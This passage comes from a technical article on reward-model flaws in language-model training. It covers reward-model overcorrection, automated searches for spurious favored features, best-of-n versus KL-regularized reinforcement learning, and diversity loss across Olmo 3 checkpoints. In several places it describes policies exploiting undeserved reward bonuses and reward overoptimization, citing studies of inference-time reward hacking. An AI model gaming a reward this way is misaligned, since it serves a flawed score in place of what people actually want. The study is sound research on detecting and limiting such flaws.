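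As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added it to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned the reward models to keep preferring the other answer. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not overvalued those two features, so the new examples overcorrected.

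Overcorrection also occurs in released reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) lengthened correct answers to grade-school math problems and compared them with wrong answers. An older reward model was more likely to score the correct answer above the wrong one when the correct answer was longer. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length, were less likely to do so. Fein and colleagues reduced both errors by removing the direction in the model's internal activations that separated long answers from short ones. The technique did not work well for sycophancy or a preference for particular models' writing styles.

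A reward model should give an answer the same score with or without a harmless feature, and labeling pairs of answers as ties teaches this more directly than penalizing the feature. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) attaches two answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie, so that the model learns not to reward features such as bullet points when the content is irrelevant. A developer could apply this idea to goblins by labeling answers with and without a goblin as ties.

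### Features that nobody listed

The first check included goblins only because one researcher had noticed them. Wang and colleagues tried to automate the search for such features. They had a language model read sampled answers with their scores and propose features. They then kept the features that the reward model favored but a Claude judge rated poorly, generated variations of them, and repeated the process. On Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, this produced 17 candidates, 10 of which held up on new prompts. One was a preference for triple spaces between words on political questions. The search started from a single typo in a sampled answer and moved to repeated words, then extra spacing, then triple spaces.

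This search would probably have missed the early mentions of goblins. When Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model, the search was most likely to propose the right feature if many of the sampled answers had it and many did not. A word that appears in one answer out of a thousand would rarely be in the samples. The search also discards any feature that the judge doesn't rate negatively, which could include an occasional mention of a goblin.

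It can also find biases that never affect a policy. For example, if a language model almost never puts triple spaces between words, reinforcement learning has almost no chance to reward them. Developers with limited time can therefore start with features that the reference model already produces across many kinds of prompt.

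## Choosing between best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

The harm a flawed reward does also depends on how a developer uses the scores. Suppose 0.1% of the reference model's answers mention a creature, and the reward model gives those answers an undeserved bonus of 1. In reinforcement learning with β = 0.1, 96% of answers in the target distribution mention a creature. Best-of-n can only choose among answers the reference model has written. With 16 draws, there is a 1.6% chance that at least one mentions a creature, so at most 1.6% of the selected answers can mention one, however large the bonus is.

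### The distribution that best-of-n produces

Let F(y) be the share of the reference model's answers that score below y. For y to be selected, one of the n draws must be y and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Any of the n draws could be the winner, so

π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y) · n · F(y)^(n−1)

This formula holds for continuous scores, where ties and repeated answers never occur. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact version for a finite set of answers with different scores. It is the probability that all n draws score no higher than y, minus the probability that they all score lower:

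π_BoN(y) = (F(y) + π_ref(y))^n − F(y)^n

In the continuous version, best-of-n selection multiplies the probability of an answer y by n · F(y)^(n−1), where F(y) is the fraction of the reference model's answers that y outscores. At n = 16, an answer that outscores 99% of the reference model's answers becomes 13.8 times as likely, and one that outscores 90% becomes 3.3 times as likely. A median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Only answers above the 83rd percentile become more likely.

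Since F(y) is never more than 1, best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that this limit also holds when answers can repeat. The KL-regularized target has no such limit, so an answer with a reference probability of one in a million can end up with nearly all the probability if its score is high enough.

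F(y) also depends only on the order of the scores, so the selected answer stays the same if every margin doubles or if training on one label per pair inflates the margins. Reward collapse doesn't change the selected answer either, provided that the collapsed scores keep the correct order and don't tie.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, connect the two methods. If the reward is log F(y) and β is 1/(n − 1), the target distribution of reinforcement learning is proportional to

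π_ref(y) · exp((n − 1) · log F(y)) = π_ref(y) · F(y)^(n−1)

Best-of-n selection produces the same distribution as KL-regularized reinforcement learning in which the reward is the logarithm of an answer's percentile among the model's own answers and the penalty weight β is 1/(n − 1). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Garbacea and Veitch, 2024) reaches a similar result. Best-of-16 corresponds to a β of 0.067. Although this penalty is weak, selection barely distinguishes among the best answers, because the logarithm is nearly flat there. It raises the probability of an answer at the 99.9th percentile only 1.15 times as much as that of an answer at the 99th. Reinforcement learning on the raw scores with β = 0.1 would raise it about 2,000 times as much, if the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Sessa and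 colleagues note that the best-of-n reward mainly discourages bad answers, and they conjecture that this makes it harder to exploit.

### The same margin under each method

Suppose there are only two answers, and the better one has a probability of 10% under the reference model. Best-of-16 misses it only if all 16 draws give the other answer, which happens 0.9^16 = 19% of the time. The better answer therefore gets 81%, whatever the margin. The target distribution depends heavily on the margin:

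| Reward margin | Equivalent preference for the better answer | Its target at β = 0.1 | Its share under best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 11% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 23% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 69% | 81% |
| 1 | 73% | above 99.9% | 81% |

Best-of-16 and reinforcement learning leave the lower-scoring answer the same probability when the reward margin is about 0.37. At larger margins, best-of-16 leaves it more, which limits the damage from inflated margins. Reinforcement learning leaves it more at smaller margins, at least in the ideal case.

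*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives an approximation that extends this comparison to prompts with many answers. Under strong assumptions, best-of-n behaves like the KL-regularized target with a β proportional to the standard deviation of the scores of the reference model's answers to that prompt. At n = 16, β is about 0.62 times the standard deviation, so best-of-16 acts like β = 1.2 when the standard deviation is 2 and like β = 0.06 when it is 0.1. By this estimate, best-of-16 stays closer to the reference model than a target with β = 0.1 whenever the standard deviation exceeds about 0.16. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has an effect similar to scaling β this way.

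### How many answers remain

Best-of-n can still sharply reduce the variety of answers if there are few distinct answers to choose from. The table assumes that the reference model gives each distinct answer the same probability and that the reward model ranks them all.

| Distinct answers under the reference model | Effective number under best-of-16 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16 |
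| 1,000 | 160 |

With ten answers, the top two together get 97% of the probability. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, but that limit does little to preserve variety here, because an answer that starts at 10% needs to become only ten times as likely to replace all the others.

A prompt may have ten answers or thousands, depending on what counts as distinct. The reference model can word a river metaphor in many ways, and the reward model scores each wording differently. If river, thief and glacier metaphors all have the same range of scores, both best-of-n and the ideal target of reinforcement learning favor higher-scoring wordings without changing the proportions of the three ideas.

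The methods differ when one idea tends to score higher than the others. Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers are glacier metaphors, which score 0.5 higher on average than the other answers. Scores within each idea are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-16 then raises the glacier's share from 10% to about 20%, while the reinforcement learning target at β = 0.1 raises it to 94%. But if the reward model gives every wording of an idea nearly the same score, best-of-16 mostly returns the highest-scoring idea, as it does with the ten answers in the table.

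### Distance from the reference model

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model follows from the same formula. It is the average of log(n · F(y)^(n−1)) over the selected answers. The average of log F(y) for the highest of n draws is −1/n, so

KL(π_BoN ‖ π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 16, the formula gives about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treated it as always exact. It is exact for continuous scores and close when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 16, the error is below 0.01 nats if every answer is rarer than one in 48,000, as most long answers are. In the two-answer example above, the true divergence is 1.42 nats. With two equally likely answers,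 the true divergence never exceeds log 2 = 0.69 nats, although the formula grows without limit as n increases.

A small divergence does not guarantee variety. Selection between two equally likely answers removes almost all variety at a cost of 0.69 nats. Selection among a thousand costs 1.84 nats and leaves 160 effective answers. For a reference model with many equally likely answers, the effective number falls by a factor of exp(KL), which gives a rough guide to choosing n:

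| n | Highest possible win rate over the reference model | KL divergence | Effective answers remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.19 | 82% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 53% |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 | 16% |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 | 4% |

The win rates use the upper bound n/(n + 1), also from Beirami and colleagues. A win here means that the reward model scored the output higher, not that a person preferred it.

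Reinforcement learning usually moves much farther from the reference model than best-of-n selection does. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied both methods with a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers. They optimized a language model against smaller reward models trained on the larger one's choices. With best-of-n, the KL divergence from the reference model was about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000. With reinforcement learning, which they ran mostly without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no penalty. Reinforcement learning diverged far more for the same improvement.

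Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much two methods have optimized, since a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. When they compared the methods by the smaller reward model's score instead, the results looked more alike, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher score from the large reward model. A policy with a larger KL divergence has therefore not necessarily lost more variety, so comparing variety requires measuring the answers themselves.

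### An early controlled comparison

In 2024, Kirk and colleagues compared best-of-n selection with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open language model, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, and trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons. They used the same reward model for both PPO, with β = 0.05, and best-of-16. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Best-of-16 did better than PPO, and PPO did better than the fine-tuned reference model, on both Reddit posts and news articles. On a separate instruction-following task, PPO did better than best-of-16.

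In samples of 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, PPO greatly reduced per-prompt diversity on two measures, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams and embedding distance. It also reduced across-prompt diversity, but much less. Best-of-16 kept across-prompt diversity at or above the reference model's level on the same two measures. The methods did not differ meaningfully on a third measure, based on entailment and contradiction.

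Kirk and colleagues conclude that using a reward model cannot by itself explain the loss of across-prompt diversity under PPO. That conclusion is reasonable for the way they used the reward model, and best-of-16 also produced better summaries, so it did not keep its diversity by sacrificing quality. But best-of-16 stays within 1.84 nats of the reference model, and the same scores might reduce diversity if a developer applied them more strongly. The comparison therefore does not fully separate the effect of the reward from that of the optimizer.

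The result was also less clear when the experiment was repeated with best-of-64 on OPT, an older family of models. Measured by embedding distance, best-of-64 had slightly lower across-prompt diversity than the reference model at all five model sizes. At the largest size, 6.7 billion parameters, the reference model and PPO both scored 0.73 and best-of-64 scored 0.71. By the same measure, PPO clearly reduced per-prompt diversity at that size, from 0.45 to 0.06.

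The main gap is that Kirk and colleagues reported per-prompt diversity only for the reference model and PPO, not for best-of-n. Mathematically, best-of-n should lose variety mainly within a prompt, and across-prompt diversity can't measure this loss because it uses one answer per prompt. They also ran initial diversity tests on instruction following and saw no meaningful differences. They suspect that their measures suit short answers and that PPO's longer answers distorted the comparison.

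Filling the gap in the same way would take 128,000 generations, because each of the 500 posts needs 16 selected summaries and each selected summary needs 16 draws. A developer can get an estimate from fewer by drawing 64 answers to each prompt and ranking them by score. The answer in position j from the bottom gets a weight of (j/64)^16 − ((j − 1)/64)^16, which is its chance of winning if best-of-16 draws from those 64 answers with replacement. The weighted average distance between pairs, counting an answer's distance from itself as zero, then estimates how much two selected answers would differ.

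### What later studies measured

Few studies have directly measured per-prompt diversity under best-of-n. Most later comparisons measure how many samples from the original model it takes to match one sample from the trained model. This tests whether training made existing answers more likely or produced answers that the original model would rarely produce.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning for image generation, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 398 new prompts. For each prompt, a vision-language model selected the best of 16 images from the original model. In the main test, which counted an image as correct only if two other automatic judges accepted it, the selected images were correct 9.3 percentage points less often than single images from the version trained by reinforcement learning. When people judged the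 images in two checks, the gaps were smaller, at 5.5 and 6.5 points.

Most of the gap came from prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another. On these, a person found a correct image among eight from the original model 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. On the other four fifths of the prompts, best-of-16 was about as good as one image from the trained model. With 128 attempts per prompt, the trained model alone solved 20 prompts and the original alone solved 3. Given 1,024 attempts, the original solved half of the 20 it had missed.

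The number of samples best-of-n needs to match reinforcement learning depends strongly on the task. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025), which trains models to write code that draws pictures, estimates that an early checkpoint would need at least a million samples to match later ones, compared with an earlier estimate of 100 to 1,000 for mathematics. The graphics figure is extrapolated from fitted curves, but such cases can arise because best-of-n multiplies the probability of a good answer by at most n. If the reference model gives a good answer once in a million draws, best-of-16 can raise that to at most 16 in a million.

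Developers can also apply best-of-n to a policy after reinforcement learning, but the benefit depends on how much the policy's answers still vary. Training with automatically checked rewards can reduce best-of-n quality at large n. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses this by training the policy to maximize the best score in a group of samples instead of the average, and reports that this works on coding tasks.

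### Training a policy to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n distillation trains a policy to produce the answers that best-of-n would select, so each answer takes only one generation. The simplest version fine-tunes the policy on selected answers. This minimizes the KL divergence averaged over best-of-n answers, which penalizes the policy for giving any of them low probability. Sessa and colleagues combine this divergence with the one averaged over the policy's own answers, which penalizes the policy for writing answers that best-of-n would rarely select. In a summarization experiment with n = 8, the combination reduced both divergences.

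The practical algorithm, J-BOND, compares one answer from the policy with two from an anchor, a slowly updated copy of the policy. If the policy's answer scores below both, its reward is −log 16; otherwise it is zero. Losing to both by 0.001 therefore brings the same penalty as losing by 10, so inflated margins have no effect. A median answer loses to both with probability one quarter, so its average reward is −log 2, which equals log F(y) at the median.

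The moving anchor weakens the protection that a fixed n provides. Applying best-of-2 to the output of best-of-2 is the same as best-of-4, so four ideal rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-16, and ten rounds to best-of-1,024. By the exp(KL) estimate, ten rounds would leave about 0.3% of the effective answers. A developer who wants variety therefore has to decide when to stop, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

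Sessa and colleagues trained Gemma 7B with J-BOND and with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm at four values of β. J-BOND reached higher rewards at the same KL divergence than the standard algorithm did at any of the four values. Gui and colleagues report that their distilled policy had high win rates and that its answers changed little in ways unrelated to the preference. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) also reports high rewards while staying close to the reference model. These results are encouraging, but closeness to the reference model does not measure variety, as the case of two equally likely answers shows.

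### Softening the selection

A developer can also still draw several answers but select among them less strictly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes drawing n answers and selecting one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(R(y)/λ). This method approaches ordinary best-of-n as the temperature λ approaches zero, and an ordinary draw from the reference model as λ grows.

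For a fixed λ, the output distribution of soft best-of-n approaches the KL-regularized target with β = λ as n increases, and the divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The size of the reward margin affects the result again, but a small n still limits how much likelier an answer can become. In the example where the better answer has a 10% chance of being sampled, soft best-of-16 with λ = 0.1 returns it about 22% of the time when the margin is 0.1, close to the target of 23%. When the margin is 1, it returns that answer 81% of the time, because the other 19% of groups of 16 samples don't contain it.

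This combination suits prompts with many good answers. In the earlier example of ten equally good metaphors with small scoring errors, ordinary best-of-16 leaves 1.8 effective metaphors, while soft best-of-16 with λ = 0.1 leaves more than seven. However, soft selection sometimes picks an answer that is actually worse. Inflated score margins also reduce the benefit, so the scores need calibration first.

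Soft selection with few draws only approximates the full target. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's bound guarantees a divergence from the target of at most 0.1 nats if λ is at least 0.5 and n is 16. At λ = 0.1, the same guarantee requires about 55,000 draws. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) instead samples the number of draws from a Poisson distribution and shows that the result can come very close to a KL-regularized target.

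Regularized best-of-n has a different purpose, and it can reduce variety. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add a bonus for resembling the other draws:

selected answer = the draw with the highest R(y) + w · (average similarity of y to all n draws)

When w is large, the method selects the draw most similar to the others. Suppose 12 of 16 draws use a river metaphor, 3 use a thief and 1 uses a glacier, and that similarity is 1 between draws with the same metaphor and 0.7 between the rest. The average similarity is 0.93 for a river draw and 0.72 for the glacier, so the glacier's reward has to be 0.21 · w higher for it to win. Jinnai and colleagues designed the method to avoid strange answers that score well only because the reward model is flawed, and it outperformed ordinary best-of-n in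 a wide range of settings. For creative requests, though, its preference for common answers acts much like typicality bias.

### Matching the method to the use

Best-of-16 takes about 16 times as much compute for every answer, while reinforcement learning adds compute only during training. Bhatnagar estimates that the extra compute for best-of-16 equals 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts. Best-of-4 generates a fifth as many extra images, so it would take about 670,000 prompts to reach the same total if compute scales with the number of images. Best-of-n is therefore better suited to small services, experiments and occasional high-value requests, and reinforcement learning or distillation to heavy traffic.

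Best-of-n is also easier to correct. Jinnai and colleagues point out that it needs only a new reward model when preferences change, and that it works with language models whose weights the developer can't access. If an audit finds that the reward model gives a bonus for goblins, correcting it fixes best-of-n from the next answer on, while a policy trained with that reward model has to be retrained.

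Best-of-n is the safer choice when the reward model ranks answers well but exaggerates the differences between their scores. If the ranking is unreliable, more draws can make the answers worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that performance commonly rises with n and then falls. Jinnai and colleagues cite an experiment with 25% label noise in which performance fell beyond 16 draws, and they saw a decline beyond 32 when their own reward model had little training data. A developer should therefore choose n by having people, or a judge not used in the selection, evaluate the selected answers.

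When variety matters, a small n is often enough. With ten equally likely metaphors, best-of-4 leaves about 5.3 effective metaphors, while best-of-16 leaves 1.8. Best-of-4 can still win up to 80% of the time. If the scores separate weak metaphors from good ones but can't reliably rank the good ones, soft selection lets the developer draw more candidates without always returning the same top-scoring one.

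## Measuring how much diversity the reward signal costs

The usual training metrics don't measure how much variety the reward has removed, whether a developer uses best-of-n or reinforcement learning. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the typical pattern, in which the reward rises, the KL divergence levels off, and each answer scores well on its own. A policy that always compares time to a river can do well on all three. Developers can detect the missing variety only by comparing several answers, and most training loops don't include that step.

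### A controlled comparison

To measure how much a reward reduces diversity, a developer can train two policies that differ only in the reward, using the same starting checkpoint, prompts, algorithm, KL penalty and number of steps for both. The developer then draws the same number of answers per prompt from each policy and from the starting checkpoint, with the same sampling settings.

A third run with random rewards shows how much the optimizer narrows the policy by itself. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of language models, includes such runs, although they were meant to check whether test questions had leaked into the training data. Best-of-n sampling with the same reward model is another control for the optimizer.

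The next step is to measure diversity twice, over all the answers and over the acceptable ones only. Suppose the starting model gives 16 metaphors for time: six rivers, three thieves, three glaciers and four weak answers with nothing in common. Policy A gives eight rivers, four thieves and four glaciers. Policy B gives 15 rivers and one thief. If diversity is the share of pairs that use different ideas, the results are:

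| Model | Weak answers | Diversity, all answers | Diversity, acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 of 16 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Policy A | 0 of 16 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Policy B | 0 of 16 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Someone who grades one answer at a time could rate the two policies equally. But policy A lost almost nothing except bad answers, while policy B also lost most of the good alternatives. A simple ratio expresses the difference:

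share due to narrowing = fall in diversity among acceptable answers / fall in diversity among all answers

The share is about 10% for policy A and 80% for policy B.

The developer should decide what counts as acceptable before looking at the results, and have the answers assessed by people or a judge that played no part in the training. The comparison should include only prompts for which both models gave at least two acceptable answers, because a weak model may succeed only on easy prompts. For the Vendi score, both sets of answers must also be the same size, because the maximum score grows with the number of answers.

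### Thirteen checkpoints of one model family

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured diversity at each stage of training for Olmo 3. They used 13 released checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters. One is the pretrained base model, three belong to the Think line, which reasons in writing before it answers, and three belong to the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The other six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

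The 15 tasks included summarization, code, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and removed the written reasoning before measuring anything. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
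|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised data therefore caused most of the narrowing before developers applied any reward. SFT makes the example answers more probable, and a model trained to the optimum reproduces their distribution. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote Think's roughly 2.3 million examples. If those two models compared time to a river in 90% of their metaphors, a perfectly trained student model would do the same. In practice, the student's outputs can be even less varied. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) suggests that large models can overfit during SFT and become too confident in a few of the possible solutions.

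The Instruct figure of −38 combines the effects of Think's SFT and Instruct's own. Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's SFT then raised diversity by 24 points. Karouzos and colleagues credit Instruct's broader mix of sources for the increase, but they note that retraining an already narrow model could also have contributed.

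Measuring every loss against the base model also makes the effects of later stages look smaller, because less diversity remains for them to remove. Instruct entered DPO with 62% of the base model's diversity and lost 23 points, or 37% of what it had left. Reinforcement learning then removed 13% of the remainder. For Think, DPO removed 11% of what was left and reinforcement learning added 12%.

The averages combine very different results across tasks. On GSM8K, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37. On story writing, reinforcement learning lowered Instruct's diversity by 4 points and Think's by 1. Each stage of each line also has only one checkpoint, so an average change of 4 or 5 points could differ in another training run.

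Sampling settings don't explain the large losses. Using a temperature of 0.6 for every model lowered the base model's embedding distance by 11% compared with its recommended temperature of 1.0. The losses would have looked slightly larger if the base model had been sampled at 1.0.

### More varied words, fewer ideas

The same training often seemed to increase variety as measured by expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD). On story prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, but embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 effective stories out of 16 to 2.6.

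These results are compatible because the two metrics measure different things. EAD pools the words of all 16 stories, so a phrase repeated within one story lowers it just as a phrase shared by two stories does. Embedding distance compares whole stories. A model that tells the same plot 16 times in different words can have a high EAD and a low embedding distance. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models use varied wording to express much the same content. Part of the rise in EAD could also come from less repetition within each story, which they did not measure separately.

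During Think's reinforcement learning, both measures reversed direction, with EAD falling on nearly all tasks and embedding distance rising on most. A developer who tracked only EAD would have concluded that SFT usually added variety and reinforcement learning removed it.

### Removed errors and lost alternatives

Six of the tasks have answers that a program can check, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured embedding distance among correct answers alone. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column shows the ratio given earlier, calculated from their published values.

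| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Share due to narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

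In their summary, Karouzos and colleagues put the share due to narrowing at 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for the mathematics tasks, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. The main conflict with their table is over MBPP, where 38% matches the table's share due to removed errors, not its share due to narrowing.

On five of the six tasks, most of the lost diversity was among correct answers. The HumanEval figure suggests the opposite pattern, but it is weak evidence. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts, so its diversity among correct answers was measured on at most 23 problems.

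Variety among correct answers can be useful in practice. On the algebra task, RL-Zero-Math and a version of Think with its written reasoning switched off each answered about 49% of problems correctly on the first attempt, but RL-Zero-Math's correct answers were about twice as diverse. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised RL-Zero-Math's accuracy by 15 points and the Think version's by 7.

Karouzos and colleagues did not make this split for stories, which have no correct answer. A language-model judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept about 100% of the base model's variety, but their stories won only about half of the comparisons. To estimate how many good stories training removed, someone would have to grade all 16 stories from each model and compare only those above a fixed standard.

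Diversity figures need quality figures beside them, as one summarization result shows. When Karouzos and colleagues switched off Think's reasoning, embedding distance on one set of news articles rose from 0.091 to 0.220, although they conclude that switching it off does not restore diversity. The share of summaries that the judge preferred to the reference summary also fell from 98% to 50%, so much of the added variety may have come from worse summaries.

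### What this implies for reward models

The small loss of diversity during Olmo 3's reinforcement learning may not carry over to learned reward models, because that stage relied largely on verifiable rewards. Programs compute these by checking an answer, running code or testing whether a response follows an instruction, and they usually give every correct answer the same score. A learned reward model rarely gives two good metaphors the same score, and a small β magnifies the effect of that difference on how often the model uses each one.

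Karouzos and colleagues call the rewards verifiable, but *Olmo 3* describes a mixture of verifiable rewards and scores from a language-model judge, Qwen3 32B, which rated answers to chat prompts between 0 and 1. Chat prompts made up 21,387 of the 104,869 prompts for Think (20%) and 49,950 of the 171,950 for Instruct (29%). About two thirds of the chat prompts came from sources with reference answers, which leave less room for the judge's own preferences. The rest came from a collection of real chatbot conversations and made up 7% of Think's prompts and 11% of Instruct's.

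The judge may also have had little left to change in the policy's style. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers in Think's DPO pairs, and QwQ-32B, from the same family, wrote many of Think's SFT examples. If the judge gave higher scores to its own family's style, the policy had already learned much of that style before the judge scored anything.

The RL-Zero-General checkpoint gives a little more evidence about judges, because its training included chat prompts. Averaged over the 15 tasks, it kept 87% of the base model's diversity as measured by embedding distance, the lowest of the six RL-Zero checkpoints. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, it kept 49%, and its answers beat the base model's in 77% of comparisons. However, the checkpoint trained only on precise instructions kept 55% on Alpaca, and one of the two trained only on code kept 56% (the other kept 98%), so the judge may not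 be the cause.

The DPO stage doesn't test a separate reward model either. DPO has only an implicit reward, which comes from rearranging the formula for the target distribution:

implicit reward of y = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant for the prompt

The preference pairs determine what this reward favors. For Think, the developers paired each answer from Qwen3 32B with one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B and labeled the larger model's answer as preferred, so nobody compared two equally good answers. For Instruct, they added pairs selected by a GPT judge, made sure the candidates included weak models' answers, and used the worst answer as the rejected one. Instruct's 23-point loss shows that training on preference pairs can remove a lot of variety, but doesn't measure how much a reward model trained on the same pairs would have removed.

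### Why other studies put more of the loss at the reward stage

Earlier studies disagreed about which training stage reduced diversity. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* informally compared a base, a supervised and an RLHF model from OpenAI on a few prompts. On one prompt, the base model had the least varied predictions. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, followed a series of models through a controlled training pipeline and found that supervised and reward-based training had different effects on the diversity of token predictions and on the diversity of finished outputs. Karouzos and colleagues cite this work as attributing the loss of diversity in creative tasks to the reward step.

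The finding by Kirk and colleagues that PPO greatly reduced the per-prompt diversity of summaries also points to the reward stage.

Several differences in design could explain why Karouzos and colleagues found so much less:

- **The reward.** Kirk and colleagues used a reward model trained on human comparisons of summaries. Most of Olmo 3's rewards came from programs that check answers.
- **The supervised data.** Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned on Reddit summaries by many different people, which probably left more variety for PPO to remove than examples from two related models would.
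- **The baseline.** If SFT leaves 38% of the base model's diversity and PPO then removes half of that, PPO has cost 19 points and SFT 62. A study that starts from the supervised model would report only PPO's loss, as 50%.
- **The measure.** A model can become more certain of each next token without its finished answers becoming equally alike, so studies that measure tokens and studies that measure whole answers can blame different stages.

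Kirk and colleagues also used a KL penalty and Olmo 3 did not, but it is harder to say in which direction this affected the results. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* proves that, for a simplified problem with a fixed set of answers, GRPO and another common algorithm lose diversity without a KL penalty. Think's small gain in diversity during reinforcement learning does not fit that prediction. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's answers already varied so little that training without a penalty could bring back answers SFT and DPO had suppressed. Some of the gain was among correct answers, whose embedding distance on IFEval rose from 0.159 to 0.187.

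None of these experiments varies the supervised data and the reward together. A direct test would start from two checkpoints, one fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples and one on a broad set. It would train each checkpoint twice, once with a program's checks as the reward and once with a learned reward model. If the reward model removed much more variety from the broad checkpoint than from the narrow one, the order of the stages would explain much of the disagreement.

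### Whether the lost answers are still available on request

A policy that always gives the river metaphor may still be able to write a good glacier metaphor when asked. Dierking and colleagues distinguish default collapse, in which a model rarely expresses alternatives when the prompt doesn't ask for them, from steerability loss, in which it also becomes worse at expressing them when the prompt does.

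Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. They did this for both sides of six values and tested the models on new questions. SFT alone produced default collapse. Within a small fraction of the first pass over the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions. DPO and RLHF also produced default collapse. In the RLHF runs, the researchers calculated the expected reward over the answer options exactly instead of sampling answers, so unlucky samples can't explain the result.

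All the training data in these experiments favored one side, so the results show what each method can do but not how much each contributes in an ordinary pipeline. Stronger optimization did more damage. The models were less likely to follow instructions to take the other side when they were trained for more steps, or with a weaker KL penalty for the same number of steps.

In most failures, the model also couldn't identify which answer matched the requested side. Training it only to identify the matching answer restored much of the lost steerability and mostly preserved its default behavior.

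A developer can add a similar check to the measurement by asking both the starting checkpoint and the trained policy for a metaphor about time that doesn't involve water. If both write good ones, the reward has changed what the policy writes by default, and better prompts can recover some of the variety. If only the starting checkpoint does, the reward has also reduced the policy's ability. The format of the check matters, because some of Dierking and colleagues' models could still argue for the untrained side in their own words after they stopped choosing it in multiple-choice questions.

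## Reshaping the score of each answer to keep several good ones

A developer who finds that training has removed good answers can change the reward before the next run. Clipping or calibration can bring the scores of good answers closer together, but even with equal scores, a good answer that is rare in the reference model stays rare, because the target distribution keeps the reference model's ratio between equally scored answers. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) to address both the unequal scores and the rarity. It changes individual scores and doesn't need to measure how similar two answers are.

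### How MARA changes the scores

A rare answer becomes as likely as a common one if it scores higher by β times the logarithm of their probability ratio under the reference model. MARA adds exactly that amount:

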